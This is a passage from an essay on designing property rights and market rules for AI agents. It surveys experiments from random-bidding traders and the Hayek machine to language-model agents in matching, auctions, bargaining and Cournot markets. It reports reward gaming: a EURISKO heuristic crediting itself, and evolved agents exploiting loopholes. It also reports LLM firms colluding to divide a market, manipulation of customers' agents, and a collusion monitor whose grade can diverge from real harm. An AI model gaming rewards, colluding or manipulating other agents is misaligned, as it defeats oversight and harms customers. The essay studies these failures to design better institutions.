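Early experience also affects later cooperation. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson's *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange* found, in an experiment with three virtual villages, that groups with a history of unenforced property rights had more trouble specialising and trading over long distances. In the experiments in Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues' *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (2018), people could resist theft at a cost to both sides. Many began by trying to take from others but moved over time to giving and receiving voluntarily. Enforcing property rights from the start may therefore prevent a bad start, though some groups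 recover without enforcement.

The participants in all these experiments played for small sums, and most groups were students who met for about an hour. They were strangers, but they had grown up with property. In 60 sessions of four related experiments, Wilson counted 397 uses of "steal" and its other forms, about 50 times the usual frequency in American English, although the instructions never called taking an item theft. In one session, a participant kept catching circles that others had already claimed, so the rest agreed to steal only from that person and kept to the agreement. They could do so because they already shared an understanding of what counted as stealing. A mixed population of AI agents may lack this understanding, so its rules have to define violations more explicitly.

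### What these institutions relied on

The institutions in these studies relied on conditions that people mostly took for granted:

- Lasting identity. A list of defaulters is useful only if the people on it cannot come back as someone else. A medieval merchant had a face, a home town and relatives. An AI agent that its principal can copy and rename has none of these.
- Memory. Someone has to remember who broke the rules. In Milgrom and colleagues' model this is the judge, while neighbours do it in a village. An AI agent may start each task with no memory of earlier ones, but this is the easiest condition to replace, because it can query a shared record before every deal.
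- Something to lose. Merchants wanted to return to the fair, and Ostrom's farmers needed water every year. An agent that exists for a single task has no future trade to protect. Its principal usually does, so the record should list unpaid judgments against the principal. The fair-wardens' threat against London suggests a further step, which is to exclude all agents from a provider that won't make its customers pay.
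- Slow entry. A newcomer to an irrigation system usually had to acquire land there, and a merchant had to travel to the fair. In Milgrom and colleagues' example, cheating gains 6, the profit from nine honest trades. If a cheat could buy a new name for less than 6, cheating and starting again would be better than paying damages. New AI agents would therefore need to leave a deposit of at least that size or begin with very small trades.

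Fast trading also weakens a court of this kind. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, the judge settles each dispute before the merchant trades again. If an AI agent can complete ten trades while the first complaint is pending, it can cheat in all ten and gain 60, while the future trade it gives up is worth 6. The operator has to decide complaints faster or limit how much an agent can trade before its earlier deals have settled.

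## Evidence from software agents before language models

Merchants and farmers understand their own interests, remember past dealings and expect future ones. Researchers can build artificial agents without these abilities and measure how much order the rules still produce. From the 1980s to the early 2020s, they experimented with agents that chose at random, evolved from random code or learned by trial and error.

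### Traders that bid at random

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an ask. Stock exchanges work this way. The equilibrium price is the one at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith found that people trading in a double auction soon settled near this price, even though each knew only their own values or costs.

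Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that the idea came from a course on program trading, where the students wanted to compete against a program by their teacher. He and Gode wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and 200, and a buyer bid a random price between 0 and its value. The programs had no memory and did not learn. A second version removed these price limits, so that traders could also buy and sell at a loss.

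Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, gives the efficiency of each market, meaning the profit that all traders made together as a share of the most they could have made:

| Traders | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 78.3% |
| Random, no losses | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

Gode and Sunder found this so surprising that they spent months looking for errors in their software.

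A small example shows how random bids can lead to a good result. Suppose two buyers value a unit at 90 and 50, and two sellers have costs of 30 and 70. The best outcome is a single trade between the first buyer and the first seller, which creates a gain of 60. The first buyer outbids the second 72% of the time because it picks its bids from a wider range, and the first seller usually asks less than the second for the same reason. Since the auction matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, the right pair will probably trade first. The other two then cannot trade, because the buyer never bids more than 50 and the seller never asks less than 70. Without the ban on losses, they might trade anyway and reduce the total gain by 20.

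The wrong pairs sometimes trade. If the first buyer buys from the second seller, and the second buyer from the first seller, the total gain is 40 instead of 60. Sunder describes a simple model with one ideal pair and an unlimited number of other traders who can prevent that pair from trading with each other. Even in this model, random traders who avoid losses achieve at least about 80% of the possible gain on average.

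In experiments with people, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price lowered prices, although in theory it should have had no effect. Duffy reports that Gode and Sunder later found the same result with random traders. The ceiling cuts off the highest bids and asks, which lowers the average price without any change in the traders' strategy.

### Whether the ban on losses is a market rule

Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses "market discipline". Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could enforce it. An exchange can block bids that exceed a buyer's funds, but not bids that exceed what the good is worth to the buyer, because that value is private. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the ban describes how the traders behave, so the experiment does not show that rules alone make a market efficient.

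Sunder replies that the condition is so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from a limit on spending. He also concedes that traders need the judgment to avoid losses, and that the freedom to refuse an offer doesn't help a buyer who doesn't know what a good is worth. Gjerstad and Shachat are right about what an exchange can enforce, but a principal can impose the ban on its own agent by setting a maximum price for each purchase in software that the agent cannot change. The experiment suggests that a double auction allocates goods well even when agents with such a limit have very little skill.

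The claim that prices converge is weaker. Within each trading period, the units with the highest values and lowest costs tend to sell first, so the range of possible prices narrows until the next period begins and the full range returns. Gjerstad and Shachat found that prices in a typical period had a standard deviation of 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. Duffy describes an experiment by Brewer and colleagues in which the experimenters replaced every unit as soon as it traded. Random traders' prices no longer converged, while people still found a stable price.

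Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that when supply and demand are asymmetric, even the average price among traders who choose prices at random can differ from the equilibrium price. Suppose ten sellers each have one unit that costs them 50, and five buyers each want one unit that they value at 100. Half the sellers will be left with their goods, so competition should push the price down to 50. But if sellers ask random prices between 50 and 200 and buyers bid random prices up to 100, all trades happen between 50 and 100, and the average price is too high. Gode and Sunder had used a market in which the random prices fell about equally on both sides of the equilibrium.

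In this example, any five trades create the full gain of 250, so the mistake affects only how buyers and sellers share it. In other markets, random traders also lose some of the possible gain. Van Boening and Wilcox, whose work Duffy also reviews, studied a market that sellers had to pay a large cost to enter, without knowing how many others would enter. People did much worse there than in an ordinary double auction, and random traders did even worse than people.

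Cliff and Bruten gave their traders a small amount of learning, which brought prices much closer to those of human traders than Gode and Sunder's had been. Each trader aims for a profit margin. It raises the margin when recent deals suggest that it could have got a better price, and lowers it when it is losing trades to competitors.

### The same rules with unequal traders

All the random traders followed the same strategy, so Gode and Sunder's experiment could not show how a market divides its gains between strong and weak agents. In 2001, researchers at IBM let people trade against two kinds of program, including an adapted version of Cliff and Bruten's. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, reports that the programs earned 102% and 103% of what they would have earned at the equilibrium price, while the people earned 88% of theirs. The rules were the same for everyone, but the programs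 took part of the people's share. A double auction therefore does not protect a weak agent the way a strategy-proof auction does.

A tournament at the Santa Fe Institute in the early 1990s showed how much a strategy's success depends on the other agents. Researchers entered more than 30 trading programs for prizes totalling 10,000 dollars. The winning program, by Todd Kaplan, mostly waited while others bid against each other, then took the deal once bids and asks were close. Cliff notes that the strategy relies on other traders' bids and does badly against copies of itself. A market full of such agents would have few bids. An operator who tests a market on a varied population may therefore miss what happens when most principals choose the same successful agent.

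Traders in these experiments also knew what each unit was worth to them. But when people buy something partly to resell it, its value depends on what others will pay. Duffy and Ünver modelled an asset with a known expected value that fell over time. They kept the double auction but changed the random traders in two main ways. Bids and asks partly followed the previous period's average price, and traders became less likely to buy as the final period approached. Prices rose far above the asset's value and then crashed, much as they had in experiments with people. The auction's rules could not prevent this, because every trade was voluntary and every buyer could pay.

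### Processor time and memory as property

A few years before the random traders, Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, proposed markets inside computers. They called such systems agoric, after the Greek word for marketplace. Their agents were objects, meaning pieces of software of any size that communicate by sending messages.

Programmers had already given objects something like property to prevent errors. In early programs, one part could change data that another part relied on. Encapsulation prevents this by letting an object's data change only through the object itself. Miller and Drexler's companion paper, *Markets and Computation*, argues that computer science had reinvented property rights this way. The paper secures these rights with a strict rule about access. An object cannot contact another by guessing its address, but only if it created that object, received access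 from its own creator, or got access in a message from an object that already had it.

Such a system prevents theft in the strict sense. Miller and Drexler write that its objects could no more steal than people can travel faster than light. This holds even for very clever objects, provided the underlying system has no flaws.

The next step was to extend ownership from data to processor time and memory. Many operating systems gave each running process an equal turn on the processor, so users could get more time by starting more processes. If four users run one process each, each gets a quarter of the time. A user who starts six more then has seven of the ten processes and 70% of the time. In *Incentive Engineering*, the third paper in the series, Miller and Drexler proposed auctioning each slice of processor time to the highest-bidding process instead. A process with an urgent task could bid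 more, and bids would rise automatically until they succeeded. Extra processes would bring no advantage unless their owner also had extra money.

Under the proposal for memory, an object pays rent to stay in memory and passes the cost on to the objects that need it. If none of them will pay, the system deletes it. The rent also helps an object decide what to store. Suppose other objects request a result three times an hour, and recalculating it costs 2 each time. Storing the result is worthwhile as long as the rent is below 6 an hour. If many objects need memory, the rent rises and the least useful stored results are deleted first, without a central program having to track what each result is for.

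Miller and Drexler expected very small transactions to go unpriced, because keeping accounts for them uses more resources than it saves. They expected small objects to form the equivalent of firms, which trade with the outside but follow simpler rules inside. They also listed problems that encapsulation does not solve, including fraud, monopoly and the supply of goods that benefit even those who don't pay. A system can prevent theft just by blocking an action, but to prevent fraud it would have to understand every promise that one object makes to another.

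Miller and Drexler were too optimistic about externalities, however. They thought computers need not have any equivalent of polluted air, because every basic resource could have an owner and a price. That is possible only if the operator has thought of every resource. Sending requests to Anthropic's job queue was free, and the agents flooded it. The proposals also came long before working systems. Cliff reviewed early work on market-based control and found no paper that described a system both decentralised and fully automatic.

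### Parasites in EURISKO

Miller and Drexler's best evidence for ownership came from EURISKO, a program without ownership that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics and war games. The program consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some worked on the problem, and others created, changed and judged heuristics. Each heuristic had a score for how interesting it was, and those with higher scores got more processing time.

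One heuristic reached the highest possible score without contributing anything. It added its own name to the list of creators of any heuristic that others had judged interesting, and creating interesting heuristics counted as interesting in itself. Lenat dealt with such problems by adjusting heuristics by hand and moving some of the judges to a protected level where no other heuristic could alter them. Miller and Drexler object that this protection also prevents the judges from improving. They add that as long as judges can award value at no cost, banning heuristics from rewarding themselves would only lead them to reward each other.

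Their remedy was to replace the score with money that no heuristic could create. A heuristic would have to pay for its processing time and for the help of others, and could earn money only from someone willing to give it up. Suppose two parasites have 20 units between them and pay each other for worthless services, while each also pays 1 unit per round for processing time. However much they pay each other, they run out of money after ten rounds, so the system can get rid of them without recognising that they are parasites.

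New money would come from people outside the program who pay for finished results. These customers, rather than the program, would have to judge the results. A parasite could still survive by deceiving them, but it could no longer live off the program's own system of rewards.

### An economy that bids for control of the world

Miller and Drexler had not tested the remedy. The computer scientist Eric Baum did so with a program called the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, described the first version, and Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, a more powerful one. The machine contains many small programs, each with its own money. At any time, one of them owns the whole world, meaning the problem that the machine is trying to solve. Only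 the owner may act on it. One cycle works as follows:

1. Each agent simulates what it would do with the world in its present state and estimates what the result would be worth. It bids this estimate, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder becomes the new owner and pays its bid to the previous owner.
3. The new owner carries out its actions and keeps any reward that the world pays.
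4. The next auction begins, and the owner receives the winning bid.

Suppose the machine gets a reward of 10 for solving a puzzle. Agent F buys the world for 5 and makes a useful first move. Agent S then pays F 8 for it and makes the next move. Agent C pays S 9, finishes the puzzle and collects the reward. F has gained 3, and S and C have gained 1 each. F profited without receiving the reward because its move made the world more valuable to S. An owner that doesn't want to sell can outbid everyone else at no cost, because it pays itself.

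Agents that become rich create slightly altered copies of themselves, give them starting capital and take a share of their profits. Agents whose money falls below their starting capital disappear. The first agents are random code and nearly all useless, but the system improves because agents that overpay go broke.

Baum and Durdanovic argue that agents pursuing their own profit benefit the whole system only if they cannot create money by dealing with each other and everything has an owner. Payments between agents then add up to zero, so together the agents can gain only the rewards they earn from the outside world. If every agent also accepts only profitable deals, a newcomer can make money only by increasing the total reward.

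Baum and Durdanovic also ran versions of the machine that broke these conditions:

- Extra money. When new agents arrived with money from outside, or a programming error created some, the agents learned to exploit that source and stopped cooperating on the problem. An operator who gives every new agent free credit would create a similar temptation.
- Lost money. Each agent paid a tiny tax on its computing. When Baum and Durdanovic raised the tax too far, the economy collapsed into nearly random agents. Losses are worst for long chains, because the first agents depend on money that has passed through many hands. If a tenth disappeared at every sale, a reward of 200 would shrink to less than 1 after 51 sales.
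- Insecure ownership. In some runs, the highest bidder did not always win, and each agent's chance was in proportion to its bid. With bids of 9 and 1, the low bidder would get the world one time in ten and could undo earlier work. These runs never solved a puzzle of more than six blocks.

The last change came from research on classifier systems, which the computer scientist John Holland had developed. These also consist of many simple agents that pay each other, but several agents can be active at once and usually share the reward. Suppose four useful agents share a reward of 100 and get 25 each. A fifth agent joins and interferes, reducing the reward to 90, so each of the five gets 18. The newcomer gains 18 even though it made the result worse, so evolution favours agents that are merely present when the reward arrives. Baum and Durdanovic think this is why classifier systems rarely formed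 stable chains of more than a few agents.

The main test was Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The machine has to copy the first stack by rearranging the blocks in the others, and it can move only the top block of a stack. It must also declare when it has finished, and it receives no reward before then. The machine's best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high. Hundreds of agents acted one after another in each solution. Without being assigned roles, some agents specialised in clearing away wrong blocks, about a thousand in adding the right ones, and others in declaring the puzzle finished.

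Other learning methods solved puzzles of at most eight blocks, even on an easier version of the puzzle. But both figures depend on a function that Baum and Durdanovic wrote by hand to count how many blocks are already correct. Without it, the machine solved puzzles of about 50 blocks, and the best competing method solved puzzles of four. The advantage remains large, though Baum and Durdanovic ran most of the comparisons themselves.

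Secure property rights helped the agents combine their existing abilities but did not provide new ones. On Rubik's Cube, the machine made progress for a few days and then stopped, because the next useful sequence of moves required more code than random changes were likely to produce.

Clear ownership also limited the machine to one agent acting at a time, which would be wasteful on a server that can run many jobs side by side. Dividing the server into parts with different owners would allow parallel work, but it would bring back effects that cross the boundaries between owners. Bankruptcy also worked better for Baum and Durdanovic than it would for an operator, whose users can keep funding an agent that loses money. The search for loopholes would probably be the same, though. Baum later wrote that an evolutionary program "will always discover any loophole to earn money more simply" (quoted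 in Somers, 2010, *Compuchemical Economies*).

### Protocols for agents built by strangers

The agents in the Hayek machine all belonged to one experimenter, whereas Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin's book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) considered agents from different companies. The companies' designers would first agree on a negotiation protocol, and each would then build an agent that served only its own company. The book analyzed which protocols would lead such agents to efficient deals and leave them no reason to lie.

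One of its main examples concerns postmen who can exchange letters before they set out. Suppose postmen A and B each have a letter for the same village, a round trip of 8 units. They can toss a coin to decide who takes both letters, which reduces the distance each expects to travel to 4 units. A also has a letter for a farm on the way, which would take a round trip of 4 units to deliver separately. If A declares the farm letter, whoever goes to the village delivers it without travelling any further. If A hides it, A has to make a separate trip whenever B goes to the village, so A's expected distance rises to 6 units.

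Rosenschein and Zlotkin proved that an agent never gains by hiding tasks in this kind of lottery, where one agent does everything, as long as doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately. If the agents divide the tasks between them instead, hiding some can help. An agent can also invent tasks, such as a letter to deliver. This is risky because the other courier may ask for the letter, unless the agent can quickly write a real one. The right protocol therefore depends on which lies the agents can back up.

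These results about the rules hold for any two agents that competently pursue their own interests. But the book assumed that both agents could do the same tasks at the same cost and that they would keep their agreements. The first assumption often fails in a mixed population, and the second requires someone to enforce the agreements.

From the 1990s, researchers near Barcelona, including Pablo Noriega and Carles Sierra, built systems that enforced rules on software agents, which they called electronic institutions. The first one imitated a Spanish fish market, where the price of a box of fish falls until a buyer stops it. An agent had to pass through a series of stages, such as admission, the auction and payment, each with a list of permitted messages. A small program between each agent and the market passed on a message only if the rules allowed it at that moment. Enforcement required no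 access to an agent's code or goals, and a person could take part through the same interface.

The fish market combined this prevention with penalties. If a buyer stopped the clock without enough credit to pay, the market fined the buyer and auctioned the box again. It expelled any buyer who could not pay the fine. The designers could have checked every buyer's credit before accepting a bid, but the penalty copied how a real market handles the problem.

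Such a filter works equally well for simple and clever agents, since it checks only their messages. But it cannot stop buyers from colluding outside the market or a seller from calling old fish fresh in a valid message.

### Learning agents that exclude others or make contracts

In the 2010s, researchers began to study agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Such agents can discover uses of a rule that its designer did not foresee. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind used them in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Their agents gathered apples in a simulated field. Apples grew back faster when more apples remained nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovered. An agent could also fire a beam that briefly removed another agent from the field.

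At first the agents moved almost at random and left plenty of apples. As they became better at gathering, they stripped the field and everyone's income collapsed, because any apples an agent left to regrow would go to its rivals. Later the agents learned to use the beam, which kept some of them out of the field at any time, so more apples survived.

The results changed when the researchers added walls that made parts of the field easy to defend. Some agents learned to keep others out of an area. They no longer had to hurry, and they harvested slowly enough for the apples to grow back. This supports the economic argument for exclusive ownership, because the agents had not been rewarded for conservation. But the gains were unequal, because agents without a territory had to compete for what was left. Territory was held by force, so it went to whoever could defend it. An operator can assign areas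 and block intruders in software, which avoids the fighting and allows a fairer division.

Fences are less useful when the agents have to share a resource. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), learning agents make contracts instead. Before a game, one agent proposes payments between the players that depend on their actions. If all the others accept, the software makes the payments. If anyone refuses, the agents play the game without the contract.

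Suppose an agent gains 1 by taking the last apple in a patch, which reduces another agent's future harvests by 3. Without a contract, it takes the apple. If a contract makes it pay the other agent 2 for taking the apple, it would lose 1 overall, so it leaves the apple. To get the contract accepted, the other agent may have to offer something in return, such as a payment of 1.5 if the apple is still there, which leaves both agents better off than they would be without a contract.

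The paper proves that rational agents will reach the best total outcome if they can observe everything that matters and write sufficiently detailed contracts. The agent proposing a contract only has to leave the others as well off as they would be without a deal and can keep the rest of the gain, so it wants that gain to be as large as possible. This is close to Coase's argument about free bargaining. The Myerson–Satterthwaite problem doesn't arise because the agents know one another's payoffs, so no agent can profit by pretending to value a deal less than it does.

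In the experiments, contracts raised the agents' total reward in several games where selfish learners usually do badly. In a version of the apple game, the contract penalised agents for picking apples where few were left. In another game, agents had to clean a river before apples would grow, and the contract paid those who cleaned. But the researchers had done the harder task of choosing which actions each contract would cover, and the software could observe those actions without error. The agents mainly had to settle the size of the payment, whereas language-model agents can now write terms of their own.

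## Experiments on market rules with language-model agents

Software agents in earlier decades followed rules because their programs allowed nothing else or because they had learned to by trial and error. A language-model agent usually learns a market's rules by reading a description. It may misunderstand the description, or understand it and still bargain like the people in its training text. A proof that a rule gives agents the right incentives is therefore not enough to predict how language-model agents will behave under it.

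### Truth-telling in matching and auctions

Matching mechanisms pair members of two groups, such as job seekers and companies, without using money. In deferred acceptance, one such mechanism, each job seeker submits a ranked list of companies, and a computer sends an application to the first company on it. Each company holds its best applicant so far and rejects the others, whose applications go to the next company on their lists. A company drops its current applicant if a better one applies, so no acceptance is final until the applications stop.

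Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the side that applies, meaning that no applicant can gain by misstating its preferences. The Boston mechanism, which Boston once used to assign school places, is not strategy-proof. Suppose job seeker A prefers company X to company Y, but X prefers B, who also wants X. C wants Y, but Y prefers A to C. Under deferred acceptance, A loses nothing by listing X first, because Y will drop C to take A after X rejects A. Under the Boston mechanism, every acceptance is final at once, so Y would take C in the first round and A would get neither company. A would do better to hide its preference for X and list Y first.

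*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tested these and three other mechanisms on GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five applicants and five places. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which makes a profitable lie as easy to find as possible. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of mechanism, model, setting and set of preferences. For three of the mechanisms, they could compare the agents with people in earlier experiments:

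| Mechanism | Strategy-proof | Truthful agents | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Taking turns in random order | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The efficiency-adjusted version cancels an applicant's claim to a place if the claim blocks someone else without winning the applicant the place. People were more honest under this version than under the original, although it is not strategy-proof, while the agents were more honest under the original, as the theory predicts. The third mechanism uses the kind of ranked lists that confused Li's students, but the agents almost never misreported. The human figures for this mechanism come from experiments with different instructions, so that comparison is rougher than the other two.

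The agents also exploited the Boston mechanism, and those that misreported often got a better place by doing so. They were less skilful at exploiting the efficiency-adjusted version, where many misreports left the agent worse off.

The models' behaviour matched the theoretical proofs less closely when the mechanism was more complex. Under top trading cycles, the strategy-proof method for swapping goods (no agent can gain by lying), Gemini's truth-telling rate was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism. For GPT-5.2, the reverse was usually true. An operator who replaces one model with another may therefore have to reconsider which mechanism to use.

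Outcomes also depended on whether the prompt described the same problem as a job market, a high-school entrance system or a nursery allocation. An outcome is efficient if no applicant could do better without another doing worse. Averaged over all the markets tested, 60% of outcomes were efficient in the job version and 67% in each of the others. The difference came mainly from GPT-5.2, which misreported more often when it played a job seeker.

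Even so, mechanisms mostly did better than free negotiation, in which the agents could talk for up to 30 rounds. A match is stable if no applicant and company would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated freely and the software paired them at random for conversations, they never reached a stable match in more than 60% of trials. Negotiation worked better when applicants could choose whom to talk to, and in a few settings nearly all of those matches were stable.

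The agents may have been so honest partly because they recognised the mechanisms. Their reasoning sometimes mentioned a mechanism's name or its best strategy, although the prompts contained neither. Economists have written a great deal about deferred acceptance, and the models were presumably trained on much of it. An operator who invents a new mechanism can't assume that agents will recognise it, but could publish an explanation of why honesty is in the agents' interest.

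Auction behavior also depends on the model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports 30 sealed second-price auctions with each of two small models. The bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, and the one who valued it at 90 always won. In that role, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B bid between 75 and 100 and bid 90 only once. These errors did no damage because the next bidder valued the item at only 65. An operator who checks only whether the right agent wins would miss the problem until the bidders' valuations were closer together.

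### Agreements that leave value behind

The same study tested bargaining by having two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. The first agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second valued A at 1 and B at 2. Neither was told the other's values. The best deal gives all of A to the first agent and all of B to the second, for a total value of 400. Splitting both goods equally looks fair but yields only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

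The agents bargained under three sets of rules. Under the first, they talked freely. Under the second, they used a fixed format for offers and acceptances. Under the third, they used the same format, and a program checked each message and returned any that broke the rules. The format was designed to fit into Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents of different companies. The table gives the average efficiency of the deals they reached, with 30 negotiations per cell.

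| Rules | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Fixed format | 75.8% | 83.5% |
| Fixed format and checker | 78.2% | 82.8% |

The agents reached a deal in every negotiation with the fixed format and in more than 90% of those in free conversation. The researchers first measured a much lower rate for the smaller model because their software overlooked agreements phrased in unexpected ways. The agents had more trouble finding a good deal. In one conversation, they agreed to give one side 60 units of A and 40 of B. With the values above, that split creates a total value of 320, which is more than equal shares would create but a fifth less than the maximum.

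The checker made results more uniform, especially for the smaller model, but hardly changed the average result. Such a program can reject an offer made out of turn, but it can't identify when both agents would gain by trading more of A for B. To find those trades, the agents would have to explore each other's priorities, or the operator would have to replace bargaining with a mechanism that collects their valuations.

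In a third task, three agents had to agree unanimously on who would do which of five jobs, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. A coding mistake had given all of them the same strict message format, so the researchers could not tell how much of the failure was due to the format, the weak model or the need for unanimity.

### One set of traders, five trading rules

Stronger models also trade much better under some rules than others. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave four buyers values of 100, 90, 70 and 50 for one unit each, and gave four sellers costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total gain of 120. Chupilkin kept these numbers fixed and changed only how the agents could trade:

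- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed bid or ask, and a computer matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- In a double auction, agents act one after another and can accept the best standing offer or post their own.
- With posted offers, sellers name prices and buyers choose among them. With posted bids, buyers name the prices.
- In bilateral bargaining, the software pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each side makes one proposal.

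Each model traded in ten markets of five periods under every rule. The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that the agents achieved.

| Rule | Average | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Posted offers | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
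| Posted bids | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

Chupilkin's agents captured less of the possible gain in a double auction than Gode and Sunder's random traders, which captured nearly all of it. This doesn't show that language models trade worse than chance, because the agents could act only once per period, while the random traders could keep bidding. In bilateral bargaining, the agents' results should be compared with about 84%, the average that perfect bargainers would achieve with these values, because random pairing often matches a buyer willing to pay a lot with a seller whose costs are high. Gemini came close to that limit, and Claude Sonnet stayed far below it.

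The call market did best on average because it requires the least from the agents, who only have to state a reasonable price while the computer finds their trading partners. But this advantage depended on the model, since Claude Sonnet earned more in the double auction.

Posted prices unexpectedly favored the side that didn't set them. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers set the prices and 14.3% when buyers set them. The side setting the price seems to have offered terms that were too generous. With such agents, an operator who lets sellers set prices in order to help them could hurt them instead.

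### Harm within the rules

Agents in all these markets knew what the goods were worth to them. A customer's agent looking for a restaurant or a builder has to find this out from the businesses, which want the sale. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies such trades in a simulated market with synthetic customers and businesses. A customer's agent might need a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It can search the market's catalogue, exchange messages with the agents of several businesses, and pay for one of the proposals it receives.

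The market has the basic rules for trade. A purchase requires a proposal and a payment, nobody can take another's money, and the software handles the transaction. Under ideal search conditions, the best models achieved close to the highest possible benefit for customers, but their results fell sharply as the market grew.

Bansal and colleagues also found that every model they tested had a severe bias towards the first proposal it received. This bias gave a fast response an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as better quality did. A restaurant that answers first can therefore win a customer from one that suits the customer better, without breaking a rule or lying. Every trade is voluntary, so a court that enforces property and contracts would find nothing to correct.

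The bias also gives businesses a reason to invest in speed rather than quality, which resembles the race in Anthropic's job queue. The operator could end the race by collecting proposals for a minute and delivering them all at once. But if the customer's agent then chose whichever proposal was at the top of the message, the choice would be effectively random. The agent would still need to compare the offers, or the market would have to compare them for it.

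A seller can use free text to persuade as well as to inform. Bansal and colleagues also tested how easily businesses could manipulate customers' agents and found weaknesses across models. A rule against false statements would cover some manipulation if someone checked the statements, but it would not cover misleading emphasis on true facts or a flattering tone.

### Fines for dividing a market

Sellers can also harm customers by cooperating. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether public rules with automatic penalties can prevent this. They used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms sell the same two products, and each can make one of them more cheaply than its rival. The firms can't talk to each other, but they see past prices, quantities and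 profits.

The experiment builds on an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms earn more by dividing the market than by competing. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm leaves one product to its rival, it makes 60 units of its cheaper product, the price rises to 70, and it earns 1,800. Neither firm needs to propose this division, because each can see from past results that it is more profitable.

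Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, the agents had only the instruction to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion, market division and restricting output. The third regime enforced its rules through a public "governance graph", which lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them:

1. A firm starts as active, with no penalty.
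2. If a monitoring program finds signs of collusion, the firm receives a warning.
3. If the signs persist, the firm pays a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of 200 dollars.
4. If it continues even then, the program can suspend it from the market, for example for five rounds.
5. A firm that behaves well for two rounds can earn a credit, which reduces its penalty and helps it return to the active state.

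The monitor uses fixed thresholds rather than a language model. A second program applies the penalties. It can make only the moves in the graph, and a permanent log records each move. Before every round, each firm reads a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

These fines are large enough to deter firms if imposed often enough. In Lin and colleagues' numbers, dividing the market gains a firm 356 a round, and a 35% fine costs it 630. By Becker's condition, the fine deters the firm only if it has to pay in at least 57% of the rounds in which it divides the market. With a 100% fine, one round in five would be enough.

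The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against each other, with 90 runs per regime. They graded each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion).

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
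| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban helped with some models but not others. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. Pairs of different models behaved much like pairs of copies of the same model, so mixing models did not by itself prevent collusion.

The agents apparently had to experience penalties before they changed their behavior. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one penalty. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, by contrast, merchants foresee the penalties and never cheat.

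### What the collusion score measures

The grade depends on specialisation, which is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products, and concentration, which is how far one firm dominates a product. The monitor also checks for both, and the notices told firms to "diversify across commodities". A firm that followed this advice would automatically get a better grade, whether or not customers paid less.

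The same numbers show how far the grade and the harm to customers can diverge:

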